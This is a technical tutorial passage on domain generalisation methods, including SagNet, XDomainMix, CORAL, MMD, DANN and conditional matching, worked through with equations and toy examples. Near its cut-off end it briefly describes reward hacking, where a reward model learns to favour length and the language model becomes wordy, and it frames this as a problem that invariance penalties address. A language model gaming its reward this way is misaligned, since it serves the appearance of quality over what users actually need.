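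$$L_c=\ell\big(G_c(\mathrm{SR}(z,z')),y\big),\qquad L_s=\ell\big(G_s(\mathrm{CR}(z,z')),y\big),$$

$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log G_s(\mathrm{CR}(z,z'))_k .$$

Each training step uses them in turn:

1. It lowers L_c by updating the extractor and the content network.
2. It lowers L_s by updating the style network alone, which gets better at predicting the class from style.
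3. It lowers L_adv by updating only the extractor's normalisation parameters, the learned scales and shifts that set each channel's level and contrast.

The adversarial loss is smallest when the style network gives every class the same probability. With the seven classes of PACS and a weight of 1, that minimum is ln 7, or about 1.95. If the style network gave 94% to one class and 1% to each of the others, the loss would be about 3.96. The third step therefore pushes the extractor towards features whose statistics do not help predict the class.

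SagNet resembles methods that use adversarial domain classifiers, but its adversarial classifier predicts the class instead of the domain, so it needs no domain labels and can train on a single source domain. In the coloured digits, it would discourage the network from using colour even if colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both domains. Like MixStyle, though, it would also discourage the use of statistics that reliably indicate the class in every domain.

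On PACS with a ResNet-18, Nam and colleagues measured what each part contributes, in per cent:

| | Average | Sketches (worst domain) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.3 | 68.4 |
| Adversarial step only | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| Style randomisation only | 82.4 | 74.7 |
| Both | 83.3 | 76.3 |

Style randomisation alone is nearly the same method as MixStyle and scores about the same. The adversarial step adds 0.9 points to the average and 1.6 on sketches. As with MixStyle, these results use the position and strength that scored best on the held-out domains.

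Nam and colleagues also measured the gap between domains directly. They trained a classifier to tell two domains apart from the network's features and turned its error rate ε into a distance, 2(1 − ε), which is 1 for random guessing and 2 for perfect separation. One test compared ordinary photographs with 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. As the adversarial weight rose, the distance fell steadily and the network relied more on shape. On PACS, the distance between the source domains and the held-out domain was also smaller than with ordinary training.

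Accuracy peaked at an adversarial weight of about 0.1, although larger weights kept increasing the reliance on shape. A smaller domain gap did not guarantee better predictions. Nam and colleagues suggest that a strong adversarial term makes optimisation harder.

### XDomainMix

SagNet fixes in advance what counts as style. XDomainMix, the method in *Cross-Domain Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, decides separately for each image and each feature dimension. After a warm-up period of ordinary training, it has a class classifier and a domain classifier, both of which take the same feature vector Z as input. For dimension k it computes

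$$\text{class score}_k=\frac{\partial v_c}{\partial z_k}\,z_k,\qquad \text{domain score}_k=\frac{\partial v_d}{\partial z_k}\,z_k,$$

where v_c is the class classifier's output for the true class, before conversion to a probability, and v_d is the domain classifier's output for the true domain. If a classifier is linear, the gradient is simply the weight on that dimension, and the score is the amount the dimension adds to the output.

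A dimension is *class-specific* if its class score exceeds the median for that image, so half of the dimensions always qualify. The domain threshold moves in a cycle. At first only the top 10% of dimensions count as *domain-specific*, and the share grows in steps to 50% before the cycle restarts. Here is a feature with four dimensions, with both thresholds at the median:

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
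|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Class gradient | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Class score | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Class mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain gradient | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Domain score | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Domain mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The masks split Z = (2, 4, 3, 1) into four components that add up to the original:

- class-specific and domain-specific: (2, 0, 0, 0)
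- class-specific only: (0, 4, 0, 0)
- domain-specific only: (0, 0, 3, 0)
- neither: (0, 0, 0, 1)

XDomainMix changes only the two domain-specific components, using two examples from other domains. An example of the same class supplies the replacement for the component specific to both class and domain, and one of a different class supplies it for the component specific only to the domain. Two weights, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, set how much of the original remains.

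Suppose the partners' masks pick out the same positions, with a value of 6 in dimension 1 for the same-class partner and 7 in dimension 3 for the other. With weights of 0.75 and 0.5 on the original, dimension 1 becomes 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 and dimension 3 becomes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 5. The new feature is (3, 4, 5, 1). With probability 0.2, the method discards the component specific to both class and domain, which gives (0, 4, 5, 1). The final loss gives equal weight to the original and altered features:

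$$L=\tfrac12\big[\ell(c(Z),y)+\ell(c(\tilde Z),y)\big],$$

averaged over examples and source domains, where c is the class classifier.

The scoring rule can mislabel dimensions. Dimension 4 counts against the true class, so it carries information about the class, but its negative score groups it with the dimensions that do not. The quantile thresholds also mark a fixed share of dimensions as domain-specific, even if the features contain no information about the domain.

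One of the paper's two measures of invariance on the source domains is the squared distance between the covariance matrices of same-class features from different domains, a partial test of conditional invariance. On PACS the distance fell from 0.69 with ERM to 0.02 with the paper's method, and on DomainNet from 3.60 to 0.11. On the tissue images of Camelyon17 it fell from 0.47 to 0.19, but DSU, which resamples channel statistics, reached 0.07. Halving every feature value would divide the distance by 16 without making the model any more invariant, so these numbers are weak evidence on their own.

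The other measure, the variance of the classification loss across source domains, does not have this problem. It fell from 0.0099 to 0.0021 on PACS but only from 0.553 to 0.504 on DomainNet. Even equal losses do not show that the model uses stable features, because a model can be equally wrong in every domain.

### Two encoders and a swap loss

A method can train two encoders, each intended to learn a different part of the features, instead of scoring the dimensions of one feature vector. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach for *debiasing*, where most training images contain a misleading cue and a few contradict it. The method needs neither domain labels nor a description of the cue, but it assumes that the misleading cue is easier to learn than the real one.

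An intrinsic encoder produces z_i and a bias encoder produces z_b. Two classifiers, C_i and C_b, each predict the class from the joined vector [z_i; z_b], but each classifier's loss updates only its own encoder. Unlike C_i, C_b uses generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability given to the correct class and q is a number between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, this multiplier is 0.93 when p = 0.9 and 0.20 when p = 0.1, so the bias branch learns mostly from examples it already predicts well.

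The intrinsic branch does the opposite. It weights each example by

$$W=\frac{\mathrm{CE}(C_b)}{\mathrm{CE}(C_i)+\mathrm{CE}(C_b)},$$

where CE is each classifier's cross-entropy on that example. If the bias branch has a loss of 2.7 and the intrinsic branch 0.3, the weight is 0.9. These are the images in which the easy cue points to the wrong class.

Next comes the exchange. The method shuffles the bias vectors within the batch to form z_swap = [z_i; z̃_b] and adds

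$$L_{\text{swap}}=W\,\mathrm{CE}\big(C_i(z_{\text{swap}}),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{GCE}\big(C_b(z_{\text{swap}}),\tilde y\big).$$

GCE is the generalised cross-entropy, and ỹ is the label of the image that supplied the bias vector. The target for each classifier is still the label of the image that supplied its half of the feature, so C_i must predict its label without relying on the new bias vector, while C_b must predict ỹ from that vector.

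The timing of the exchange affects accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested the method on digits in ten colours, where colour matched the digit in all but 1% of training images. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, ordinary training reached 52.1% accuracy, and using two encoders without swapping reached 74.0%. Swapping from the start of training lowered this to 72.3%, but swapping after 10,000 steps raised it to 81.7%. Early swapping adds mainly noise because the encoders have not yet separated colour from digit.

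Lee and colleagues also checked the separation by swapping bias vectors at test time. On the coloured digits, the intrinsic classifier's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 71.4%, so it still relied partly on the bias vectors. On face photographs, where the label was age and the misleading cue was gender, the bias classifier matched gender only 49.0% of the time, which is about chance. Decoded images of swapped faces do appear to change gender, so the bias vectors contain some gender information, but the bias classifier does not follow it. They acknowledge that complete separation remains difficult, especially when real attributes are strongly correlated.

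*Robust Embodied Perception in Dynamic Environments via Disentangled Weight Fusion* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same loss to features from CLIP. It renames the bias branch the domain branch, but the branch's classifier still predicts the class label of the image that supplied the domain vector. No term in the loss trains it to identify a domain. Unlike in standard domain generalisation, the domains arrive one after another, and the method merges old and new weights so that the model does not forget earlier domains.

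Adding the swap to the rest of the method raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.3 points on three datasets. Adding the two encoders had raised it by 1.7 to 8.3 points, so most of the benefit came from the separate branches and the reweighting. On one of the datasets, CORe50, the test domains were absent from training, and the swap raised accuracy from 91.1% to 92.4%. The paper does not report how much the ablation results varied between runs. It is unclear where the swapped vectors come from, because the paper describes the partner image as coming from the previous domain, but the method stores no old images.

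### Whether the split finds the spurious part

A domain classifier and a bias encoder target different features, and neither directly targets spurious ones. A domain classifier finds features whose distribution differs between domains, but these features may have the same relation to the label in every domain.

In the balanced coloured digits, neither colour nor shape alone predicts the domain. The domains differ only slightly in how often the two agree, so even the best possible domain classifier reaches only 52.5% accuracy. A linear domain classifier on the colour and shape bits cannot use this difference. It would give both bits a weight of zero, so XDomainMix would have no basis for selecting colour for exchange.

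The opposite error, marking a stable feature as domain-specific, can occur when label proportions differ between domains. In the earlier example, where 80% of images in one domain and 50% in the other are labelled "high", shape looks high in 65% and 50% of images respectively. Shape therefore helps to predict the domain, so its scores can lead the method to discard it. The XDomainMix paper states that the method assumes similar class proportions across domains.

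The paper's main test of the scores was to delete the highest-scoring dimensions on PACS. This reduced class and domain accuracy more than deleting random dimensions or those with the largest gradients. The test shows that the scores find dimensions the two classifiers use, but not that the domain-specific ones have an unstable relation to the label.

The bias encoder avoids the problem with balanced colours, because colour predicts the label better than shape and is probably easier to learn. But a feature that is easy to learn can also be stable across domains. If large, dark nuclei were the most obvious sign of a tumour at every hospital, the bias encoder would learn them first, and the swap would train the intrinsic classifier to ignore them.

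Recent work with CLIP-type models uses language to define style. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) trains a class head and a domain head on top of the image features. Written descriptions of the style of generated images supervise the domain head, and an extra loss keeps the two heads separate. The method thus relies on a human notion of style instead of assuming that domain information is easy to learn or differs between sources. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) also uses text to separate class and domain information, but keeps both for the final prediction, which makes sense if some domain-specific features still help to recognise the class.

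### Choosing the partner

Even a correct split can fail if the replacement comes from the wrong image. Suppose XDomainMix does score colour as both class-specific and domain-specific. It then replaces the colour with that of a same-class image from the other domain. Like any same-label swap, this preserves the shortcut, because colour still predicts the class with 85% accuracy on average, ten points better than shape. Partial blending does not help, because the blended colour still leans towards the correct class 85% of the time.

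Random discarding does not stop a logistic classifier on the two bits from relying on colour. It removes colour from a fifth of the altered features, which make up half of the loss terms, so colour is missing from only a tenth of the total. The classifier gives colour a weight of ln(0.85/0.15), about 1.73, and shape ln(0.75/0.25), about 1.10. These weights remain optimal when colour is sometimes missing, so on a held-out image with both bits present the prediction still follows colour, and accuracy is 10%. In a deep network, discarding may still help by forcing the extractor to learn shape, which it might otherwise ignore. That would fit the paper's ablation on satellite images, where mixing both components scored slightly below ERM and adding the discard step raised accuracy by four points.

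The choice of partner changes the result more than the discarding does. The table assumes a full exchange of colour and equal numbers of original and altered examples:

| Partner's class | Colour agrees with label, altered examples | Colour agrees with label, all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 85% | 85% |
| Random | 50% | 67.5% |
| Different | 15% | 50% |

Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time whichever partner is used, so it becomes the better predictor when the partner is random or from a different class. XDomainMix uses different-class partners only for dimensions with low class scores, which are the least likely to contain a shortcut. This restriction reduces the risk of exchanging shape by mistake, which with a different-class partner would make shape agree with the label only 25% of the time in the altered examples.

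LISA puts the choice of partner at the centre of the method. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, do not split features at all. They mix whole examples and their labels in the same proportion:

$$x_{\text{mix}}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad y_{\text{mix}}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Here λ is a random mixing weight. On most image datasets, the method pastes a rectangle from one image into the other instead of blending them, and for text it mixes a language model's internal features. One version pairs examples with the same label from different domains, and the other pairs examples with different labels from the same domain.

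Pairing examples across domains removes a shortcut only if the domain label identifies it. LISA raises accuracy on the worst combination of colour and class in the coloured digits from 0% to 73.3%, but in that version of the dataset the domains are defined by colour. A same-label partner from another domain therefore always has the other colour, which directly breaks the link between colour and class. In the balanced version, each domain contains both colours, and the same pairing rule would still let colour predict the class with 85% accuracy.

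Yao and colleagues also tested invariance by predicting the domain from the classifier's outputs. On their coloured digits, accuracy fell from 82.9% with ERM to 58.4% with LISA. On Camelyon17, it fell only from 49.4% to 45.2%. Hospital and label are almost unrelated in Camelyon17, so there was little correlation to break. LISA worked best there when it matched examples by label, regardless of hospital.

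Some of LISA's benefit comes from changing how often each kind of example appears in training. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023) points out that choosing pairs has this effect. If 80% of a domain belongs to class A and every example is paired with one from class B, the pairs contain equal numbers of A and B. Yao and colleagues' own results support this explanation. On their coloured digits, mixing random pairs reached 3.1% accuracy on the worst group, but adding extra weight on rare groups raised this to 71.8%, close to LISA's 73.3%.

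The clearest comparison of partners comes from Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter Exchange for Robust Dynamic Domain Generalization*. They work with networks that adjust some of their own weights to each image:

$$\Theta(x)=\Theta_s+\sum_{m=1}^{4}a_m(x)\,\Phi_m.$$

The weights Θ_s and the four templates Φ_m are the same for all images, while a small module computes the coefficients a_m from each input. Parameter Exchange replaces an image's coefficients with those of another image in the batch and adds the resulting classification loss to the ordinary one. It therefore exchanges generated parameters rather than features. The coefficients cluster by domain even without domain labels, so they may carry domain information.

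On PACS, changing only the rule for choosing partners gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Partner | Average | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | 85.8 | 78.8 |
| Different class | 87.0 | 82.5 |
| Same domain | 86.0 | 80.4 |
| Different domain | 86.3 | 81.3 |
| Random | 87.1 | 81.5 |

Same-class partners did worst on both measures, as expected from the coloured digits. The network without any exchange averaged 86.2%, so the wrong partner can cancel the benefit of the exchange. Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to partners from another class changing the coefficients more. They also report that after training with the exchange, a classifier predicts the domain less accurately from the shared part of the network and more accurately from the image-specific part.

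The evidence on the partner's domain is less consistent. MixStyle improved most with partners from other domains, whereas here random partners did slightly better than partners from a different domain. Three runs per setting are too few to conclude much from a gap of 0.8 points. The 3.7-point gap in worst-domain accuracy between same-class and different-class partners is less likely to be due to chance, though it comes from one dataset and from coefficients that seem to hold little class information. Different-class partners would do more harm if the exchanged part also contained evidence for the class.

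## Matching feature distributions across domains

Exchange methods require choosing which part of a feature to swap. Enforcement methods avoid that choice by comparing the source domains directly. The simplest ones measure the distance between the domains' feature distributions and add it to the classification loss, as the Ω in L + λΩ. Most of these penalties come from domain adaptation, where they compare source data with target data instead.

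### CORAL

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares how features vary together. Write C_i for the covariance matrix of the features in domain i and d for the number of features. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, penalise the squared difference between the entries of two such matrices:

$$\Omega_{ij}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_i-C_j\rVert_F^2 .$$

With several source domains, the penalty sums or averages this difference over all pairs of domains. The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented in DomainBed also matches the means. Without the mean term, a feature with values 0 and 2 in one domain and 10 and 12 in another would add nothing to the penalty, because its variance is the same in both.

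One training step with means included looks like this:

1. Draw a batch of labelled examples from every source domain, say 32 from each.
2. Compute their features with the extractor g and the classification loss L with the classifier f.
3. For each domain, compute the mean and covariance of its 32 feature vectors.
4. Add up the squared differences in means and covariances over all pairs of domains. This is Ω.
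5. Update f to lower L, and g to lower L + λΩ.

Ω does not depend on the classifier, so the penalty changes only the extractor. Sun and Saenko chose λ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. When they set λ to zero, the distance between the domains grew to at least 100 times its size under the penalty, so ordinary training does not align the domains.

The estimates in step 3 are noisy. A ResNet-18 has 512 final features, whose covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and 32 examples are too few to estimate these accurately. Even two batches from the same hospital would therefore be penalised. *Domain-invariant Feature Exploration for Domain Generalization* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that its CORAL-based method still seemed to work on a single domain with randomly assigned domain labels. These random domains have no real difference to remove, so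 any gain must come from general regularisation or from other parts of the method.

CORAL also doesn't penalise differences beyond means and covariances. Suppose a feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability in one domain, while in another it is 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both domains, so the penalty is zero.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

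Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences in shape. It uses a kernel k(z, w), a similarity score between two feature vectors. The usual Gaussian kernel is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For features z, z′ drawn from domain i and w, w′ from domain j,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(z,z')+\mathbb E\,k(w,w')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(z,w).$$

This is the average similarity within the domains minus the average similarity between them. For the feature that CORAL missed, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives about 0.15. A training step is the same as for CORAL, with kernel averages in place of covariances.

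With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In a batch, its value also depends on the kernel's width. If the kernel is very wide, all examples look alike and the penalty compares little more than the means. If it is very narrow, each example resembles only itself, so the penalty barely reflects how the domains differ.

### The adversarial domain classifier

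Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, replace the fixed formula with a second network. Their method, DANN, adds a domain classifier h that tries to predict from the features which domain an example came from. With L_d for its cross-entropy loss, the objective is

$$\min_{f,g}\;\max_{h}\;\; L(f,g)-\lambda\,L_d(h,g).$$

The domain classifier lowers L_d, while the extractor raises it by removing whatever gives the domain away. One training step is as follows:

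1. Draw a batch from every source domain and compute the features.
2. Compute the classification loss L and the domain loss L_d.
3. Update f to lower L and h to lower L_d.
4. Update g to lower L − λL_d.

A *gradient reversal layer* between g and h lets standard software do all this in one pass. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes a layer that passes the features on unchanged and multiplies the returning gradient by −λ. Suppose that, for one weight in the extractor, the gradient of the classification loss is 0.5 and that of the domain loss is 2. At λ = 0.1 the combined gradient is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the weight still moves in the direction that helps classification, but by less. At λ = 0.5 the combined gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the weight moves in the opposite direction and classification gets worse.

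The error rate ε of the domain classifier h gives a distance between two domains, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when h can only guess and 2 when it separates them perfectly. Nam and colleagues used a variant of this distance for SagNet. The differences DANN detects depend on how capable h is. Like XDomainMix's domain classifier, a linear h can only guess the domain of the balanced coloured digits, even though the domains differ. A high domain loss can therefore mean either that the features match or that h is too weak.

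The class-conditional form, CDANN, also gives the domain classifier h the class label. The classifier can then detect differences between two hospitals' tumours, or between their healthy patches, separately from a difference in the number of tumours.

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport measures the least total movement that would turn one distribution into the other. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance, it is

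$$W(P_i,P_j)=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{(z,w)\sim\pi}\lVert z-w\rVert ,$$

where π ranges over all ways of pairing features from domain i with features from domain j. For two batches of equal size, this amounts to finding the one-to-one pairing with the smallest average distance.

The transport cost is useful when domains do not overlap. Suppose a feature is 0 throughout one domain and 5 throughout another. A domain classifier already separates the two perfectly, so changing the 5 to 50 would not improve its accuracy, and it would barely change an MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width 1. The transport cost would rise from 5 to 50, so minimising it still gives the feature extractor a direction to move.

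The drawbacks are the extra computation needed to solve a pairing problem at every step and the risk of pairing patches from different classes. For example, if one batch has 10 tumours among 32 patches and the other has 16, at least six tumour patches must pair with healthy ones, and the penalty pulls their features together.

### Why colour passes every marginal test

All these measures compare whole domains, so they measure marginal invariance. The table gives their values on the balanced coloured digits, with each bit coded as −1 or 1, and also the values when only images with the same label are compared. Values can be compared only along a row.

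| Measure | Colour only, all images | Shape and colour, all images | Colour only, within one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means and covariances, squared differences | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Best possible domain classifier, 2(1 − 2ε) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Optimal transport | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The first two columns quantify the earlier point that a marginal penalty does not penalise colour and can push a network to drop shape. A better kernel or a stronger domain classifier cannot make it penalise colour, because colour has the same overall distribution in both source domains. Within a single class, colour's distribution differs between the domains, and all four measures detect the difference, whereas shape alone would score zero in every column.

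Experiments support the part of this argument about marginal matching. In *Moment Alignment* (2025), which uses the DomainBed protocol, ERM reached 10.1% accuracy on the domain with reversed colours and CORAL reached 10.2%. Conditional matching should do better but did not. *Cross Contrasting Feature Perturbation for Domain Generalization* (2023) reports averages over the three domains of 51.5% for DANN and 51.7% for CDANN, about the same as ERM. A likely reason is that both comparisons choose hyperparameters by accuracy on source data, where colour is the better predictor. This favours settings in which the penalty is too weak to remove colour from the features.

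A different selection rule gives very different results. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) chose when to stop training using average accuracy and accuracy on the worst combination of label and colour. A model that follows colour is wrong on every image whose colour contradicts its label, so this rule rejects it. Average accuracy was 67.3% for DANN, 65.4% for MMD and 63.6% for CORAL, against 33.0% for ERM. CDANN reached only 35.3%, with a standard deviation of 24 points over three runs. Since marginal penalties cannot detect a balanced colour cue, their success here is probably due more to the selection rule and to drawing examples evenly from the domains than to the alignment. The CDANN result also shows that a penalty with the right target can still be hard to optimise.

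### Unequal label proportions

Marginal matching also fails when the domains contain different shares of each class. Suppose 20% of patches at one hospital and 60% at another show a tumour. If training has made P(Z) identical at the two, any classifier on Z predicts "tumour" equally often at both, so it must misclassify some patches at one hospital or both.

In a domain where a share π of patches are positive, q − π equals the rate of false positives minus the rate of false negatives, both as shares of all patches. The error rate is the sum of those two rates, so it is at least |q − π|. Adding the two hospitals gives

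$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\;\ge\;|q-0.2|+|q-0.6|\;\ge\;0.4 .$$

The second hospital has 40 more tumours per 100 patches than the first. Making the feature distributions identical therefore forces the extractor to give some tumours at the second hospital the same features as healthy patches at the first. The two hospitals' error rates then sum to at least 40 percentage points, so at least one is 20% or higher, even if a perfect classifier existed before the matching.

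Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this for any two groups. If a classifier predicts positive equally often in both, its error rates in the two groups sum to at least the difference between the groups' actual shares of positives. The argument also covers imperfect matching. If the classifier answers "tumour" 10 points more often at the second hospital, the bound falls from 40 points to 30.

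The better-known theorem is by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. It measures distance with d_JS, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For source domain S and target domain T, if the labels are at least as far apart as the features,

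$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(P_S^Y,P_T^Y)-d_{JS}(P_S^Z,P_T^Z)\Big)^2 .$$

The proof starts from the distributions of predicted labels, which are no further apart across the two domains than the distributions of the features used to predict them. Within each domain, the distribution of predicted labels is within √ε of the distribution of true labels. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the true label distributions is therefore at most the feature distance plus √ε_S + √ε_T. Rearranging and squaring gives the bound.

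For shares of 20% and 60% and perfectly matched features, the theorem's lower bound on the total error is only about 6 points, compared with 40 from the direct argument. The theorem's advantage is that it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which an ideal DANN domain classifier estimates. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match features and minimise source error are fundamentally flawed when label proportions differ.

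Equal class proportions do not guarantee success either. Zhao and colleagues construct two domains, each half positive, in which shifting the inputs aligns the features perfectly but matches the positives of one domain with the negatives of the other. Any classifier using these features then has error rates on the two domains that sum to 100%. *DIRL* (2020), a paper on transferring robots from simulation to reality, calls this cross-label matching. In domain generalisation, the source labels would reveal such a swap between source domains during training, but nothing would reveal one in the held-out domain.

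Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three digit datasets with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theorem, although the datasets differ in much more than their label proportions.

### Matching within each class

Conditional matching applies the same distances separately to each label y:

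$$\Omega=\sum_{y}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{dist}\big(P(Z\mid Y=y,D=i),\,P(Z\mid Y=y,D=j)\big).$$

The conditional penalty detects the colour cue, as the last column of the table shows. It also removes the label-proportion bound, because P(Z) may now differ between domains. A perfect feature that is 1 for every tumour patch and 0 for every healthy patch has a mean of 0.2 at one hospital and 0.6 at the other, so a marginal penalty would be positive. The conditional penalty is zero because the feature is constant within each class.

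Matching features class by class leaves less data for each estimate. A batch of 32 images from one PACS domain contains four or five per class, too few for a useful covariance matrix. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, batches of that size from two domains would share only about three classes if all classes were equally frequent, usually with one image each. Sampling batches by class helps, and so does CDANN's single domain classifier, which learns from all classes together. Class-wise matching is much better suited to the binary tumour task of Vardi and colleagues. No method can match a class that is missing from one of the domains.

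Conditional matching also requires labels in every domain it compares. Domain generalisation already meets this requirement because its source domains are labelled. In domain adaptation the target domain has no labels, so a method must guess them and may align the wrong classes.

Even with plentiful data, conditional matching can select the wrong feature. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, give an example that works like a scanner with a different offset at each hospital. The label is positive when a stable quantity s is at least 0. The network receives the reading x₁ = s + a, together with the offset x₂ = a:

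| | Offset a | s, positives | s, negatives | x₁, positives | x₁, negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source domain 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Source domain 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Held-out domain | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

All ranges are uniform. Within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both source domains, so it passes the conditional test. A threshold of 1.5 on x₁ classifies the source data perfectly but misses three-quarters of the positives in the held-out domain, where its accuracy is 62.5%. The right feature, x₁ − x₂ = s, separates the classes perfectly in every domain, but the conditional penalty rules it out because its distribution within each class shifts between the source domains. This can happen whenever the mix of cases within a class varies between domains, for instance if one hospital sees more advanced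 tumours.

Mahajan and colleagues also tested marginal and conditional matching on synthetic data with a simple but unstable feature and a more complex stable one. In the held-out domain, marginal methods reached 53% to 63% accuracy and conditional methods 56% to 65%, compared with 58% for ERM, and results often varied by several points between runs. The stable feature had the same distribution in both source domains, so the counterexample above does not explain the failure. They conjecture that the network learns the simple feature first and keeps relying on it despite the penalty.

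Which kind of matching is right depends on how the data arise. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, ask when a prediction would stay the same if only an irrelevant attribute of the input changed, such as the genre of a film in a review. They derive what such a predictor must satisfy:

- If the label causes the input, as a reviewer's rating shapes the text, predictions must be independent of the attribute within each class.
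- If the input causes the label, as a review's text earns it "helpful" votes, and a common cause links the attribute to the label, predictions must be independent of the attribute overall.
- If the input causes the label but the link comes only from how someone selected the data, independence within each class is again the right condition, provided the link is purely spurious.

A tumour changes how tissue looks, so pathology falls under the first point. Veitch and colleagues warn that the wrong penalty may fail to remove the attribute or may discard more information than necessary. Even the right penalty does not guarantee success, because it constrains distributions, while the goal concerns each individual input.

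### Target-conditioned representation independence

Another approach compares two parts of the representation instead of two domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) assumes that some features cause the label and others result from it. In the coloured digits, shape determines the label and the label determines the colour. The domain may change how common each shape is and how colour depends on the label, but not how the label depends on shape.

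Under this assumption, causes and effects are independent once the label and the domain are known. TCRI therefore learns two representations, Φ for the causes and Ψ for the effects, and minimises, averaged over the source domains,

$$\alpha\,L_{\Phi}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\Phi,\Psi}+\lambda\,L_{\text{inv}}+\beta\,L_{\text{ind}} .$$

- L_Φ is the classification loss of one classifier that uses Φ alone and serves all domains.
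- L_{Φ,Ψ} is the loss of a separate classifier for each domain that uses both representations, so that together they retain everything useful about the label.
- L_inv is a penalty in the style of invariant risk minimisation. It is small when the common classifier on Φ is close to optimal in every domain.
- L_ind measures the dependence between Φ and Ψ within each class and domain.

For L_ind, Salaudeen and Koyejo use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. For the n examples of one class in one domain, it is

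$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(K_\Phi H K_\Psi H\big),$$

where K_Φ and K_Ψ contain the kernel similarities between all pairs of examples, and H subtracts the averages. The value is large when examples that are close in Φ also tend to be close in Ψ. At test time, only Φ and the common classifier remain.

The independence term, L_ind, is meant to keep all the causes together. Two causes of the same label usually become dependent once the label is known. If a diagnosis requires only one of two signs, for example, a diagnosed patient who lacks one must have the other. Putting one sign in Φ and the other in Ψ would therefore raise L_ind. Methods that only require features to have a stable relation to the label have no such penalty, so they may keep only some of the stable features.

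Independence alone does not determine which features each representation encodes. Φ and Ψ can be independent if Φ encodes shape and Ψ encodes colour, if the two are swapped, or if one representation is empty. L_inv excludes colour from Φ because the meaning of colour changes between domains, and only the classification loss L_Φ stops Φ from being empty.

TCRI worked well on simulated data that obeyed its assumptions, with one cause and one effect, where it gave the effect a weight of 0.01, against 0.18 for ERM. On the coloured digits with reversed colours, its accuracy was 53.0%, against 10.0% for ERM. Salaudeen and Koyejo point to the similar accuracy in all three domains, 53% to 60%, as a sign that the model ignores colour. But the shape rule would give 75% and guessing 50%, so the model had learned little about shape either.

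Their selection rule may be partly responsible, because they chose the model with the lowest dependence between Φ and Ψ on held-out source data, and this score is zero when either representation is empty. They describe TCRI as conservative because it discards features that would have been stable enough in practice. Results on a version of PACS with a reversed link between drawing style and label show the trade-off. A variant of TCRI that penalises covariance raised accuracy on the worst domain from 31.2% to 62.3% but lowered it on photos from 97.6% to 65.0%.

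### Invariance penalties in reward models

Matching penalties also work with groups other than hospitals or drawing styles. One use is training language models from human feedback. Developers first train a *reward model* on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected by a human judge, and then train the language model to earn high rewards. If judges tend to choose longer answers, the reward model can learn to reward length itself, and the language model will learn to be wordy.

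Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into bins by an attribute such as length and treat the bins as domains. For a prompt x with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the reward model r minimises

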